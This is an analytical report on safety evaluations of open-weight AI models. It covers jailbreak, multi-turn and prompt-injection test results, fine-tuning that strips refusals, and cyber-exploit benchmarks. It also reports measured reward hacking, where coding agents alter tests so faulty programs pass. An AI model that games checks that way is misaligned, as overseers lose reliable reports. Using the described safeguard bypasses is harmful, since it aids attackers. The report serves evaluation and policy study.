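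Both benchmarks measure dangerous capability, not how often GLM-5.3 refuses to help an attacker, how well it resists jailbreaks and prompt injection, or how capable it becomes after someone fine-tunes it for harm. Neither Axios nor DeepLearning.AI reports such results or what the security partners found. Z.ai may have run such tests that neither outlet covered, although the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the company had reported no safeguard results for GLM-5.2.

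Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai staff helped to write, say that Z.ai completed its safety evaluations of GLM-5.3 before publishing the full weights. Their source is the launch post that Z.ai wrote before releasing the weights. The post is good evidence of what Z.ai planned, but weaker evidence that the evaluations were thorough or that a bad result would have stopped the release. Tse and colleagues also call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before any open-weight release, but they present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged access, which is a separate precaution.

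A staged release gives a developer time to watch how people use a model and to change plans. DeepLearning.AI listed GLM-5.3 as available by subscription and through Z.ai's API while the weights were still pending, so Z.ai could monitor requests and block users. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose this control once the weights were public. The delay did not apply to the whole family, since Z.ai released the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash in the same period.

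Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells competing closed models, but an outside test gives his concern some support. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update.

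Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders, who also need to find flaws. It claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and it offered to scan open-source projects' code. The capability scores don't measure whether attackers or defenders gain more, because the same skill helps both. But Z.ai had reason to test the new version separately, because fine-tuning alone had more than doubled the ExploitBench score. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests whenever a developer makes a material change to a model's training.

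### The developers' case for publishing less

Tampering evaluations can require a lot of computing power. A fine-tuning attack varies with the data, the training method, the number of steps and the size of each adjustment to the weights. Trying five options for each of these four settings would take 625 training runs (5⁴), before testing any other way to modify a model. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* lists computing power, development effort and disruption to infrastructure or deployment among the burdens of evaluation.

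Individual attacks can be cheap. Casper and colleagues suggest that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A developer that has just paid to train a frontier model can afford to try several attacks, even if it can't try them all, so cost is a good reason to limit testing but not to skip it.

The amount of testing should also depend on the model. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues argue in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (2026) that evaluations should provide meaningful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden. Tse and colleagues apply a similar idea to open weights, and would require the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for a model that exceeds the closed frontier, standardised tests for one that matches it, and simpler checks for one well below it. Many small models would not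 need elaborate testing under this approach. GLM-5.3 would be harder to classify because it led the frontier on one of Z.ai's cybersecurity benchmarks and trailed it on the other.

Developers also lack an agreed procedure, and Bengio and colleagues find that their approaches to reducing risk vary widely. Researchers don't even measure tampering in the same units. If one developer reports that its safeguards survived 1,000 training steps and another reports that its safeguards survived $500 worth of computing, a reader can't tell which model is harder to modify. Without a common standard, a developer that publishes a bad result may look worse than a rival that publishes nothing. Casper and colleagues say that private companies have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards.

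The law puts some pressure on developers to test their models. Tse and colleagues explain that, under the Code of Practice for the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most advanced models are expected to conduct evaluations and adversarial testing, even if they release their models under open licences. A developer could meet this expectation without publishing every result in a model card.

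Another argument for publishing less is that the people who deploy a model are better placed to test it. OpenAI points out that gpt-oss will be used in many different systems, and the company cannot test them all. The refusal rate in OpenAI's tests may not hold for a bank's chatbot or a programming assistant. A company that fine-tunes the model has even more reason to run its own tests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that developers evaluate one version before release, and that modified versions might fail the same evaluation.

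However, testing by deployers cannot replace testing by the developer. The same paper finds no mechanism to ensure that anyone evaluates modified versions before people use them, and anyone who modifies a model to cause harm has no reason to check that it is safe. Only the developer can act on a dangerous result while the weights are still private. Researchers who want to test a released model may also face obstacles. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers do not consistently offer legal protection for good-faith safety research, and that some impose legal terms or technical barriers against it.

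## Independent safety tests of models as downloaded

When a developer publishes no refusal or jailbreak results, outsiders can download the weights and run the tests themselves. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on 16 June 2026 without any results on safeguards or agent hijacking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested the model in both areas. It finished on 8 July, about three weeks after the release, according to its summary of the work (CAISI, 2026). The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), describes the tested configuration unusually clearly.

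### How CAISI set up the models

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings, so the only protection it tested was the behaviour trained into the weights. It warns that tests through Z.ai's API or a copy hosted by another company might give different results, especially on safeguards.

CAISI ran a compressed version of the model that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve this version to its own users. Compression can change a model's behaviour, so CAISI checked its installation by reproducing the scores Z.ai had published on a science test and a mathematics test. The matching scores suggest that the compressed model kept its abilities, but they are weaker evidence about its refusals, for which Z.ai had published no scores.

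The closed models in the same tests had more protection. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus as the public gets them, with system-level safeguards on, including specialised classifiers where the developer had set them up. It tested GLM-5.2 and the models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, without added safeguards, because anyone who hosts these models gets none by default. The comparison can't show that GPT-5.5 has better refusal training than GLM-5.2, since a classifier may have done some of the blocking.

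For its capability tests, CAISI instead used versions of the closed models with system-level safeguards off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. A closed model's capability and refusal scores therefore come from two different configurations, while both of GLM-5.2's scores come from the same one.

CAISI did not test any copy of the model with its refusals removed. It calls its safeguard results a lower bound because they measure only how easily a person can misuse the model through prompts.

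### Thirty malicious requests

The cybersecurity test consists of 30 requests, each sent as a single message with no follow-up. They cover planning attacks, writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), sabotage and evading common defences. Attackers and defenders do much of the same technical work, so CAISI gave every request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. This makes the results easy to interpret, because a model has no good reason to comply, but the test doesn't measure how models respond when attackers leave their purpose out.

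CAISI sent the requests plainly and then with jailbreaks. It tried 30 publicly available jailbreaks and reported the most effective one for each model. Other language models graded the responses in two ways. The compliance score is the share of responses that fully complied with the request. The detail score is the percentage of relevant keywords that a response contained, according to a rubric written for that question.

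These scores can move in opposite directions. A jailbroken model may agree to help but answer too vaguely to be useful, and a response that doesn't fully comply may still contain useful information. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, with or without a jailbreak, and the best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in its responses. A compliance score alone would not have shown this loss of detail. But counting keywords can't establish whether instructions would work, so a fluent answer that uses the right terms but gets the procedure wrong can still score highly.

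Thirty requests are too few to distinguish between models that perform similarly. If a model complied with three of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true compliance rate would run from about 2 to 27 per cent.

Reporting only the best jailbreak can also make a model look worse than it is. If all 30 jailbreaks had a true success rate of 10 per cent and their results were independent, the best would typically succeed on about seven of the 30 requests, or 23 per cent, by luck alone. Testers can avoid this by choosing the jailbreak on one set of requests and measuring it on another. CAISI did so for its hijacking attacks but describes no such split for the jailbreaks. GLM-5.2's low compliance is more impressive because this method could have inflated it. However, a developer can train its model against public jailbreaks, and CAISI did not report an attack on these requests tailored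 to GLM-5.2.

### Biology questions

CAISI wrote its own set of sensitive biological questions and keeps it private. This keeps the questions out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether a responsible model should have refused them all. CAISI does not say how many questions the set contains.

GLM-5.2 fully complied more often than the American models and gave more detail, but it answered less often than the other Chinese models. As in the cybersecurity test, jailbreaks often made answers less detailed. The American models had their system-level safeguards on, so classifiers may account for some of the gap between them and GLM-5.2.

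CAISI scored these answers for compliance and detail but not for accuracy, so a detailed false answer counts against a model as much as a correct one. The results show that GLM-5.2 was more willing than the American models to discuss these subjects, but they do not measure how much its answers would help someone cause harm.

### Hijacking an office assistant

For its hijacking tests, CAISI gave each model tools for handling email, calendars and documents in a simulated workplace, and hid malicious instructions in the material. It tested 12 combinations of four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instructions. For each combination, it used a development set to select the best of 31 public attacks, then measured that attack on separate test cases. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

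CAISI then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks adapted to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models. Its perfect score in the first test therefore applies only to a fixed list of known attacks. The second test is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but it is weak evidence for ranking the models because it used only one malicious task, hidden in one place, with five runs. CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" than other open-weight models.

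People can also find attacks that aren't on a fixed list. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition run by the security company Gray Swan in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. Every model failed at least some of the time. The results came out three months before GLM-5.2, so they don't cover that model, but they suggest that a model with a score of zero against public attacks may still be vulnerable.

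### Ten exploit tasks without a refusal

CAISI's last safeguard test used ten tasks from ExploitBench. In each task, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the patch for the flaw. It must build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before the model or its safeguards stopped the work, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

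The same weights had refused most of the 30 malicious requests. CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with offensive work when the user states no malicious purpose. ExploitBench tasks don't identify the user as a criminal, and a model that refused all of them would be of little use to a browser company's security team, which might reasonably ask for the same exploit to find out how serious a flaw is.

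ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting a program, with milestones from crashing it to running code of the attacker's choice. Across all 41 tasks, GLM-5.2 reached 21.4 per cent of the milestones, while GPT-5.5 reached 40.7 per cent and Opus 4.8 reached 38.1 per cent with their system-level safeguards off. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2 is close to the 24.4 per cent that Z.ai later published, which gives some support to Z.ai's testing of capabilities.

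Ten tasks leave considerable uncertainty about how often GLM-5.2 would refuse such work in general. If its true refusal rate were *r*, and the tasks were a random sample, the probability of seeing no refusals in ten tasks would be (1 − *r*)^10. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest refusal rate that is still compatible with the result at a one-sided 95 per cent confidence level:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

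GLM-5.2 might therefore refuse up to about 26 per cent of similar tasks. If CAISI had run all 41 tasks and again seen no refusals, this upper bound would have fallen to 7 per cent. Getting it below 1 per cent would take 299 tasks with no refusals.

The tasks all involve flaws in one piece of software, presented in the same way. They are not a random sample of everything an attacker might want, so the calculation does not extend to a request to break into a company's network. The long exchanges within a task add little evidence, because hundreds of messages about one exploit all follow from a single request.

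For misuse risk, though, it matters little whether the true refusal rate is zero or 26 per cent, because even at 26 per cent GLM-5.2 would accept about three tasks in four on the first attempt. If a second attempt were independent of the first, the model would refuse both about 7 per cent of the time. The uncertainty matters more when comparing GLM-5.2 with another model that refuses occasionally.

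### SaferAI's test through Z.ai's service

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's API. The model refused none of the tasks in offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology (knowledge with both legitimate and harmful applications), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity benchmark on it. The Next Web does not give the number of tasks, which is needed to calculate a bound like the one for CAISI's ten.

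SaferAI's result differs from CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cybersecurity requests, but it agrees with CAISI's exploit test, because both used technical tasks. CAISI got different results in its own two tests, with the same weights on the same servers, by changing the kind of request. Its 30 questions stated a harmful purpose, and its ten exploit tasks did not. The difference in biology may have a similar cause, since a dual-use task can look like ordinary laboratory work, while CAISI chose its questions because they were sensitive. This is harder to confirm because neither set of questions is available for comparison.

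SaferAI and CAISI also tested different configurations. An API provider can add filters, change the system prompt or run another version of the model. Filters would normally produce more refusals, so they can't explain why SaferAI saw fewer than CAISI did on its malicious questions. SaferAI's test does show that any protections Z.ai was running on its service did not stop these tasks, which CAISI could not have discovered from the weights.

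*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's own filtered service with the official weights run unfiltered on another company's servers. But only the hosted version used the model's reasoning mode, so the filter was not the only possible cause of any difference. To measure the effect of hosting, a tester would need to send the same requests to both versions and keep everything else the same.

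CAISI's results suggest that GLM-5.2, used in a public chatbot, will refuse most people who bluntly ask for help with a cyberattack. They don't suggest that it will refuse a skilled attacker who breaks the work into technical tasks. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’* (Callahan, 2026) reports a similar failure in British and American government tests of Kimi K3.

Tests of GLM-5.3 produced worse results than CAISI's jailbreak test of its predecessor. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Their attacks also differed from CAISI's, so the worse results do not prove that Z.ai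 weakened its refusal training between the two versions, but they do show that one model's test results are a poor guide to its successor's.

### Fewer refusals from Kimi K2.5

An April 2026 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 compared refusals with capability. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, the researchers came from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University and several other institutions. They compared the model with GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The tests covered cybersecurity, political censorship, alignment, and misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

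Kimi K2.5 had similar dual-use capabilities to GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but refused significantly fewer requests related to these weapons. Both results matter because a model that answers everything but knows little may be less dangerous than one that refuses half of all requests and answers the rest expertly. CAISI's biology test measured how willingly models answered but not how accurately, so it could not distinguish between these cases.

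"Significantly fewer" does not give the size of the gap, and a company would need the rates themselves to decide how much protection to add. The evaluation was also not fully independent, because it was connected to a fellowship run by Anthropic, which developed one of the comparison models. Refusal rates for the original weights also do not last long once someone sets out to change them. *Automated draft from LLL*, a machine-written summary of the same research, reports that a tester cut refusals from 100 to 5 per cent using less than $500 of computing power.

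### Longer conversations with eight models

CAISI sent each malicious request as a single message, but an attacker can keep talking after a refusal. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker spreads the attempt over a conversation and adapts each message to the model's last reply. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models for the technology company Cisco, using both single-message and multi-turn attacks. The table gives the success rates for the two types of attack and the ratio between them.

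| Model | Single message | Conversation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |

For the first column, Chang and colleagues sent each model 1,024 prompts chosen at random from Cisco's private database. For the second, they defined 96 malicious aims and pursued them with five conversational strategies, usually over five to ten turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old in November 2025, generated the attacker's messages and classified each attack as a success or failure.

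The average attack success rate was 13.11 per cent for single messages and 64.21 per cent for conversations. Much of the increase may come from the extra chances a conversation gives an attacker, since seven independent attempts at 13.11 per cent each would succeed at least once about 63 per cent of the time. The averages alone therefore don't show that models are especially weak in long conversations. For Gemma, however, this calculation predicts 69 per cent and the measured rate was 26 per cent, so attempts on the same model are not always independent. The two tests also used different prompts, so the ratios between their success rates are only approximate.

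Chang and colleagues attribute Gemma's result to Google's emphasis on safety, and the high rates for Llama and Qwen to a focus on capabilities, based on what the developers wrote in their technical reports. Gemma-3-1B was also by far the smallest model tested, with about one billion parameters, and a model that small may be bad at following a long conversation or producing the harmful content. Chang and colleagues suggest that future research compare different sizes of the same model, which would help separate these explanations.

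Using GPT-3.5 Turbo as both attacker and judge saves labour, but if it misinterprets a conversation during the attack, it may misjudge the outcome for the same reason. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the results may include false positives and false negatives, but do not report having people check a sample to estimate how many. A stronger attacker might also have succeeded more often.

The size of the conversation test is also unclear. Chang and colleagues report 499 conversations across all the models, which, if split evenly, would be about 62 for each model, or 12 for each strategy. But they also report a success rate of 94.78 per cent for one strategy against Mistral Large-2, which requires at least 115 conversations. The 499 probably refers to each model. If so, the margin of error for Gemma's result is about four percentage points, compared with 11 for 62 conversations.

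OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-20b reports that the model refused between 96.0 and 98.2 per cent of jailbreak prompts, which implies a failure rate of 1.8 to 4 per cent. Chang and colleagues consider their single-message failure rate of 6.35 per cent roughly consistent with this. OpenAI's figures therefore held up fairly well in a similar outside test, but the failure rate in conversations was 39.66 per cent, roughly 10 to 22 times the rate implied by the model card.

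Chang and colleagues queried some models through APIs and ran others locally, without saying which, so some results may reflect a host's settings or filters as well as the model as downloaded. Cisco sells the testing product they used, and the paper recommends buying professional AI security products. It does not test any of the models with added guardrails, so it provides no evidence of how much guardrails would help.

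### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026 to compare models on 17 benchmarks, one of which measures prompt injection. According to iAfrica, attackers compromised NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3 per cent of cases within 15 attacks, the worst result of any model. Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 2.3 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

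If the 15 attacks were independent and equally effective, these results would mean that each attack succeeded about 17 per cent of the time against Nemotron, 7 per cent against Kimi and 0.2 per cent against Gemini. An office assistant that reads hundreds of outside emails gives attackers many more than 15 chances, so even the best model's rate could be a problem if a successful attack let someone steal data.

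Alice reported that extra training had improved Nemotron's resistance to indirect prompt injection by 41 points. If those were percentage points and the model had started from the 94.3 per cent attack success rate in Gray Swan's test, more than half of the attacks would still have succeeded after training. Alice described the trained model as competitive with a leading closed one, so Alice probably used an easier test or the model started from a much lower attack success rate.

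Another benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a high score without completing the task. A coding agent might alter a test so that its faulty program passes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes in 0.8 per cent of cases across 25 scenarios, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 4.1 per cent. Open-weight models from NVIDIA, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. But two closed models also had high rates, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 per cent.

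Keeping the weights private evidently did not prevent reward hacking, which happens without an attacker. A filter designed to catch dangerous requests is unlikely to block an agent that is cheating on an ordinary programming task. Google made both the model that best resisted prompt injection and one of the models that cheated most often, so a company should look for test results on the exact model it plans to use.

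Gray Swan must have repeated its 25 scenarios or given partial marks to get a rate of 0.8 per cent, because one failure in 25 single pass-or-fail runs would give 4 per cent. Repetition makes the estimate for those scenarios more precise but does not test new kinds of situation, so the small gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may not hold elsewhere. The gap between those models and Grok is far too large to dismiss for this reason.

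Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, says that companies hosting an open-weight model themselves want to know that it has "reasonable alignment built in". The two news reports do not say whether Gray Swan hosted the open-weight models itself or which safeguards were active on the closed ones, so readers can't use the tracker's figures to isolate the behaviour of the weights, as they can with CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2. iAfrica also reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, but gives no rates.

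Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software that attacks a customer's AI agents to find weaknesses, and a guard called Cygnal that blocks attacks while the agents are running. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. NVIDIA helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks, although it is unclear from the two news reports whether the prompt injection test is one of them. NVIDIA's own model still came last in that test. NVIDIA's involvement may matter more for its next models, because it will know in advance what scores well on the benchmarks it helped develop. If a later Nemotron does much better on those 12 benchmarks, it would take a test that NVIDIA had no part in to show that the improvement is general.

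## Testing capability once safeguards no longer hold

CAISI's safeguard results for GLM-5.2 are only a lower bound on misuse, because anyone who has the weights can change them and may get more from the altered model than any prompt would get from the original. Refusal rates for the original model can't measure that difference.

Refusals can make a model look much less capable than it is. One of OpenAI's biology tests asks for long written answers about the stages of a biological attack, and human experts score about 20 per cent. The released version of gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer, but a copy that OpenAI trained further scored higher than the experts.

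Evaluators measure capability separately from refusals. In a capability test, they either choose tasks that don't trigger refusals or switch the safeguards off, then record what the model can do. In a tampering evaluation, which is much rarer, they first alter the weights as an attacker might, then test the altered model. Tse and colleagues say that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on worst-case behaviour, while tampering evaluations give a tighter upper bound. Even that bound isn't strict, since an attacker with better data or more money might get further than the tester.

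### OpenAI's attack on its own model

The most fully documented tampering evaluation is the one OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on it. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods.

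The researchers trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0 per cent, and they found that this kind of training could leave general abilities intact. They then trained further copies to be as capable as possible in biology or in cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks a third danger, AI that improves itself, but the researchers didn't test for it because they thought the model was far from a worrying level and that further training would not bring it much closer.

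The researchers compared the altered copies with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological threats.

The table gives the results of OpenAI's four biology tests for the copy trained in biology.

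| Test | What it measures | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of a biological attack | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
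| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing errors in unpublished procedures | Worse | Significantly better |

The copy did well on written questions but did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had built training data for that skill. They wrote TroubleshootingBench for this study to test it. Scientists with doctorates supplied procedures they had used themselves and that nobody could find online, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. However, the expert comparison used only 52 questions, so a score near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

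SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered copies performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from letting the model browse the web. Neither helped much in cybersecurity, where the original gpt-oss had never refused a test task. The researchers trained a copy on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find hidden text. Its score on a separate set of professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. They also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, which require a long series of steps, and no model, including o3, completed any of them without hints.

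Many of the failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long commands would take, used tools badly and gave up too early on promising approaches. Extra attempts could make up for some of this, but the researchers estimated the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker searching copies of public software for flaws might be able to tolerate that many failures, but probably not one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

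### From test scores to limited harm

Before the release, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached that level. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and concluded that it would not. In the version of the study for a machine-learning conference, Wallace and colleagues (2026) write that the results led them to believe that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited".

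The comparison with other open-weight models supports this conclusion more strongly than it may seem to. The researchers gave gpt-oss extra training but tested the other models without any, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with DeepSeek R1-0528 or Kimi K2. If they had given those models extra training too, the added risk of gpt-oss would probably have looked smaller.

The comparison with o3 is harder to check because it relies on OpenAI's judgment that o3 is below the High threshold. METR, which reviewed the method, asked for clear criteria for that threshold. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain its reasoning. Outsiders can therefore see roughly where gpt-oss ranks among other models, but not how close it came to High.

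METR's review improved the study. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR counts eight as implemented and one, the request for clear criteria, as partly addressed. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days. OpenAI also approved METR's account before publication and had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change. OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, also chose the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the final decision.

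The result also depends on the attacker OpenAI had in mind. Few criminals have millions of dollars to spend on computing, so the test was demanding in that respect. A government could spend more, and so could a biotechnology company that retrained the model for legitimate research and then published its own version. METR mentions a case like the company's and notes that it fell outside the review. The researchers acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biological text that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. The weights will also remain available to people with better tools and data than anyone had in 2025.

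### How the comparison has changed since 2025

New rival models came out even during OpenAI's study. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking were released after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so its results exclude them. A year later, the open-weight models available for comparison were much better at attacking computer networks.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI launched on 16 July 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI first published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

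In one test, models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. UK AISI and CAISI estimate that this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven of ten.

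One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so the average number of steps is better evidence of Kimi K3's capability. But an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a reliable model. If the true rate were 10 per cent and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would give about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success.

The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones. It had no staff or software defending it, setting off alerts carried no penalty, and its designers had built in a route for the attack. The model also started with access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own when somebody gives it initial access and tells it to attack.

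Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks or trying to write exploits, so an attacker would have had little reason to remove its refusals for tasks like these. The American closed models ran with their system-level safeguards off, as in CAISI's capability tests of GLM-5.2, so a member of the public would find them less helpful than these scores suggest.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

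UK AISI got the lower figure from 70 short tasks that each tested a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February on these tasks. The higher figure came from the 32-step network attack, on which GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. UK AISI gives less weight to the second result because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it did not try to optimise their performance.

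In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps that UK AISI had seen. The institute warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. Kimi K3, released three months later, still fell well short of the leading closed models. When the leading models are improving quickly, even a short delay can mean a large difference in ability.

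Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws during the delay before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. UK AISI found that the open-weight models' own safeguards would do little to slow an attacker down. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but it usually complied when the testers asked again.

### How well safeguards resist tampering

Published weights would be safer if developers could train safeguards that survive further training by others. Researchers have tried this with refusals and with "unlearning", which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Casper and colleagues find that attackers have consistently undone leading methods within dozens of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment to the weights.

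Papers that introduce new defences often report much better results, with models resisting thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best result Casper and colleagues know of is resistance to several hundred training steps. These figures aren't directly comparable, since one step may use many examples. But a defence's designers may also test it against attacks like those they built it to resist, and miss others. The defences that last longest tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

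To make such results easier to compare, *TamperBench* (2026) applies the same nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences and some without. Readers can see whether one defence outlasts another under the same attack, but not whether either would survive a kind of attack that wasn't tested.

Even a safeguard that nobody could remove would leave a gap, because a user can give the model a textbook or scientific paper containing the knowledge it lacks. Casper and colleagues report that some unlearning methods stopped the original model from using such material, but no longer did so after the model was tampered with.

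Ready-made copies of open-weight models with their refusals removed are now common. Hugging Face lists over 6,000 models modified this way with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from 2026.

The count is a rough guide to supply. One original model can give rise to many listings, so there may be fewer than 6,000 distinct models, and some of the increase may reflect Hugging Face's growth. The count also leaves out models altered in other ways, and it doesn't measure how often people download these models or what they do with them. NPR found mostly anecdotes about their use, including a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. NPR also reports legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist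 attacks.

Training a model to be better at biology or hacking is harder than removing its refusals because it takes specialist data and skill. Even OpenAI's best methods produced little improvement in cybersecurity. An altered copy from Hugging Face may therefore be no more capable than the original, but it will refuse far fewer requests.

### Thinking Machines' test of Inkling

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues described gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model they knew of with such tests. Thinking Machines Lab has since reported a similar test for Inkling, its first model, released on 15 July 2026 (Ghaffary, 2026). Inkling has 975 billion parameters, and its model card is much shorter than Willison (2026) had come to expect from American AI companies.

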